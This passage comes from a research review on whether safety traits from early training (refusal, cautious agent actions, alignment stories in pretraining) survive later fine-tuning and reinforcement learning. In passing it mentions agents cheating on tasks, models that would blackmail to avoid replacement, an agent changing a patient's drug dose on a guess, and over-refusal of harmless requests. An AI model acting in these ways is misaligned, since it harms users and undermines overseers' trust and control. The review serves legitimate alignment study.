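Two models can also behave alike after SFT but respond differently to the next stage of training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model that was partway through pretraining, after 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a single source: general web text, filtered web text, discussions of norms, safety text, mathematics, or synthetic educational text. The safety text described harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts.

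All six copies then went through the same SFT, which included examples of refusing harmful requests, and then the same DPO on UltraFeedback. After SFT, the web-text copy refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety-text copy 88.2%. DPO didn't target refusals, but it reduced them. The web-text copy's refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points and the safety-text copy's by 24.0, which left the safety-text copy about 7 points ahead. A seventh copy, which had no extra pretraining before SFT, lost 37.8 points.

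The two copies looked the same after SFT, so freezing learning and comparing them then would have missed this bias. During DPO, the parameters of both copies moved by almost the same amount, which suggests that the safety-text copy wasn't simply harder to train.

Lu and colleagues tested whether the safety text had to come last by training two more copies on both the filtered web text and the safety text, in opposite orders. Across three sets of harmful requests, the copy trained on the safety text last lost an average of 20.9 points, and the copy trained on it first lost 35.9. Both were trained on the same material, so the order made the difference, and 500 million tokens of other text were enough to remove the protection.

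Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern. The researchers used GRPO to train the web-text and safety-text copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-text copy and 6.1 points in the safety-text copy. In a second arithmetic task, the losses were 18.2 and 10.5 points. The gap also appeared in a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters (25.3 against 10.5 points). It was smaller when DPO used human users' votes (9.1 against 6.8 points).

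The effect shrank when the same 500 million tokens came later in a longer pretraining run. On a slightly different set of prompts, the safety text preserved 9.1 points when added after 49 billion tokens, 3.0 after 504 billion, and about 0.5 after 4 trillion, when it equaled only 0.0125% of the earlier training. The middle figure is very uncertain, since its standard deviation across runs was 4.5 points. Longer-trained models may also lose less refusal to begin with. At the 4-trillion-token point, both copies still refused over 99% of one set of requests after DPO, so the safety text had almost no loss to prevent. But the relative amount of text seems to matter too, because a window of only 5 million tokens had almost no effect at the 49-billion-token point.

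Whether a text was labeled as safety text did not fully predict how much protection it gave. Discussions of norms contained more explicit refusals than the safety text but gave no consistent protection. Synthetic educational text gave partial protection, and after DPO, the model copy trained on it had a refusal rate that did not differ significantly from that of the copy trained on safety text.

The safety text did not clearly change the model's values either. The safety-text copy also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' outputs were. On tests of flattery, the copies' ranking depended on the scoring method, and tests of personality and values showed no consistent direction. Lu and colleagues therefore interpret the result as a change in how easily refusals wear away.

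### Safety training in agents that use tools

Refusing is often the wrong response for an agent acting on a user's behalf. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) used 144 tasks with simulated tools, most of them legitimate requests that carry some risk. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't say by how much. A Qwen model guessed 1,500 milligrams and changed the record, but after safety training it asked the user for the dose.

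Plaut trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with DPO, using half the tasks for training and the other half for testing. Another language model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness. Some models trained for safety and then for helpfulness, and others trained for only one of the two. The measure of persistence was

$$\frac{\text{Safety}(S,H)-\text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S)-\text{Safety}(H)},$$

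where $S$ means safety training, $H$ means helpfulness training, and $S,H$ means one after the other. Suppose a model scores 2.5 for safety after safety training alone and 1.5 after helpfulness training alone. If it scores 2.34 after both, 84% of the difference has persisted. That was in fact the average across the four models, at both strengths of training that Plaut tried. Individual results ranged from 64% to slightly over 100%.

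Only 4% to 11% of early gains in helpfulness survived later safety training. More should have survived if early training were hard to undo in general. The models ended up cautious whichever kind of training came first, which suggests that the safety data had a stronger effect than the helpfulness data.

Plaut points out that the DPO penalty for leaving the starting policy doesn't explain this, because the same penalty applied in the safety stage, when the models changed much more. A possible reason is that the two goals barely conflicted in the training data, where safety and helpfulness scores were almost uncorrelated. An agent that stops to ask for the dose typically scores 3 for safety and still scores 2 for helpfulness, so helpfulness training may have done little to discourage this. Plaut also hasn't ruled out that the helpfulness training was ineffective.

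### Stories about well-behaved and badly behaved AI

Pretraining text contains many descriptions of AI systems, and a model might learn to behave the way they describe. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on ordinary text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations for one model and badly for the other.

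The researchers then asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action, for example when designing its own successor. They had generated thousands of documents about the situation in each question of one set, and none for a second set. Before any post-training, the models chose the misaligned action this often:

| Text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
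|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO. With a system prompt that asked for good behaviour, the model that had seen aligned stories chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, while the ordinary model did so 34% of the time. The model that had seen misaligned stories throughout pretraining also ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. But when they added the misaligned stories only near the end of pretraining, the harm persisted.

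Adding 500 million tokens of aligned stories after the rest of pretraining also worked. After SFT and DPO, that model had a misalignment rate of 15.2%, compared with 13.2% for a model that had seen about ten times as many throughout. But the researchers trained each version only once, and their post-training had no reinforcement learning. Its safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, so they did little to train the model toward or away from the choices in the test.

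OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the same documents on a stronger model. Midtraining is a stage between the main pretraining and post-training. The researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model the size of o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of aligned stories, and another on the same amount of misaligned stories. A third copy skipped midtraining. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions, but had no safety training, which could have hidden or reinforced the effect.

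On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copy trained on aligned stories scored best of the three and the copy trained on misaligned stories scored worst, as expected, though the gaps were smaller than in the original study. In more realistic conversations, the two copies trained on stories scored about the same on all but two tests. The copy trained on aligned stories did better on a test of whether a model would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, but the copy trained on misaligned stories did better on a test of concern for human well-being.

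With both kinds of story, the models were also at least as well aligned in conversation as the third copy. OpenAI suggests that any text about alignment failures may make such failures more noticeable to a model, so that it learns good behaviour from fewer examples. This effect would resemble inoculation prompting.

When the models acted as agents, for example on programming tasks they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI says the effects tend to disappear during reasoning training. But the gap on the original questions remained, so reinforcement learning had not erased all the effects. The stories may never have had much influence on behaviour outside situations like those they described.

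Other mixtures of documents have done better. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews several 2026 studies with mixed results. In one, documents about a constitution (a written set of principles for the model) improved agents' behaviour in unfamiliar tests, and the improvement persisted through reinforcement learning. Another found benefits in several settings, but they were weaker when the model had to resist active pressure after SFT. In a third, the results depended on training settings and cues in the context.

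### The pull back towards pretraining

If later training can wear away what SFT taught, the model might be returning to its pretrained behaviour. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this tendency elasticity in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They divide it into resistance, which makes a pretrained model hard to move from its original behaviour, and rebound, which means that the further a model has moved from that behaviour, the faster it returns.

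Their theory treats a language model as a program that compresses text. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs to store it, so compression measures the same thing as training loss. Suppose a model fits a large pretraining dataset $D_1$, a small alignment dataset $D_2$, and an even smaller new one, $D_3$. Let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how badly the model compresses the first two, and let $l = |D_3|/|D_2|$. As the new dataset grows, both get worse, at rates related by

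$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}.$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means that the two sides are proportional up to bounded factors. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens roughly 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, in which the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

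The theorem is seriously limited as an account of training in stages because it describes a model fitted to all three datasets pooled together, so the order in which the model saw them has no effect. Under this theory, Lu and colleagues' two copies, trained on the same texts in opposite orders, would be identical, but refusal fell 15 points more in one than in the other. The proof also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, and Ji and colleagues name this assumption as its main theoretical weakness.

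Their experiments are more direct evidence. To test resistance, they saved copies of a model at three points during SFT, then trained earlier copies on later copies' responses and later copies on earlier copies' responses. Training a later copy on an earlier copy's responses produced a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. A later copy had also already passed through the earlier stage, so familiarity might make returning to it easier even without any pull from pretraining.

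To test rebound, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of unsafe answers or negative reviews. Models trained on more of the safe or positive examples started out better but declined faster and ended up worse. The decline then levelled off, which the researchers attribute to the models approaching their pretrained behaviour. In Qwen models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the larger ones declined faster at first, as did versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

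Later researchers have built on this result. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) argues that the new examples furthest from an aligned model's own predictions cause the most reversion. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that some of the first fine-tuning remained even after models' behaviour scores had returned to the starting level. In every run, the models still predicted their first fine-tuning data better than the original model did. Longer first training generally left a stronger trace, and models with more of it also relearned the behaviour faster. A pull towards pretraining can't explain these differences alone, because models that had fully returned to their pretrained state would be the same regardless of their first fine-tuning.

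### Why the results differ

Four of the studies varied an early stage and then kept the later training the same, which makes their results the easiest to compare.

| Study | Early training | Later training | Measure | Difference afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Safety text or web text | SFT, then DPO | Refusals | 8.2 points less refusal lost |
| Plaut | Safety DPO or none | Helpfulness DPO | Simulated actions | 84% of the safety gain kept |
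| Tice and colleagues | Aligned stories or none | SFT, then DPO | Choices between two actions | 9% against 34% misaligned |
| OpenAI | Aligned, misaligned or no stories | SFT, then reinforcement learning | Choices, conversations and simulated actions | Gap in choices, no consistent gap elsewhere |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how strongly the later training opposes the early trait. Ji and colleagues trained directly on the opposite behaviour, and a few hundred examples were enough to cause a rapid decline in the early trait. Bhatia and colleagues overturned their models' stances by using DPO on opposing answers. None of the later stages in the table was designed to remove the trait. Plaut's helpfulness data barely conflicted with safety, and Tice and colleagues' post-training mostly concerned other risks. Refusals fell sharply in Lu and colleagues' models, but neither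 the preferred answers nor the arithmetic rewards were designed to discourage them. A trait's survival through these stages is much weaker evidence of a permanent bias than its survival through training that rewards the opposite would be.

The difference between the tests and the early data explains OpenAI's result better than opposition does. Later training on mathematics and programming is unlikely to make a model more or less willing to blackmail someone, so opposition can't be the reason. The stories affected answers to questions about similar situations but had no consistent effect on behavior in conversations or agent tasks. Plaut, by contrast, trained and tested agents on different tasks of the same kind, with similar simulated tools. In Tice and colleagues' models, the effect extended to questions without matching documents, but those questions had the same two-choice format and similar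 themes.

The effect of model size is harder to assess because size varies together with the amount of pretraining. Lu and colleagues' effect faded in a model of constant size as the safety text became a smaller share of the text the model had been trained on. If OpenAI's model was trained on 10 trillion tokens, 340 million tokens of stories would be 0.0034% of that, well below the share at which the safety text stopped working. The comparison is rough, since the two studies used different texts and tests and OpenAI doesn't give the amount of pretraining. Tice and colleagues' late stories made up about 0.09% and still had a large effect. Ji and colleagues found faster rebound in larger models, but their largest had 7 billion parameters. The similarity between the two versions of Gemini at least shows that behaviour from early stages can remain in a very large model when later training doesn't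 strongly counteract it.

Finally, the studies differ in whether they measured refusals, stances or actions. Lu and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if a phrase such as "I cannot" appeared near its beginning. A trained classifier agreed on at least 97% of responses, so the measure is reliable, but a model can keep refusing out of habit while its other choices stay the same. Many of the neutral stances that models learned from WildChat were probably refusals too. Choosing the aligned action in a two-option question is closer to expressing a value, but the gap between OpenAI's models persisted on those questions without a matching gap in how they acted as agents. Plaut's agents did keep acting more cautiously, after training that directly rewarded cautious actions.
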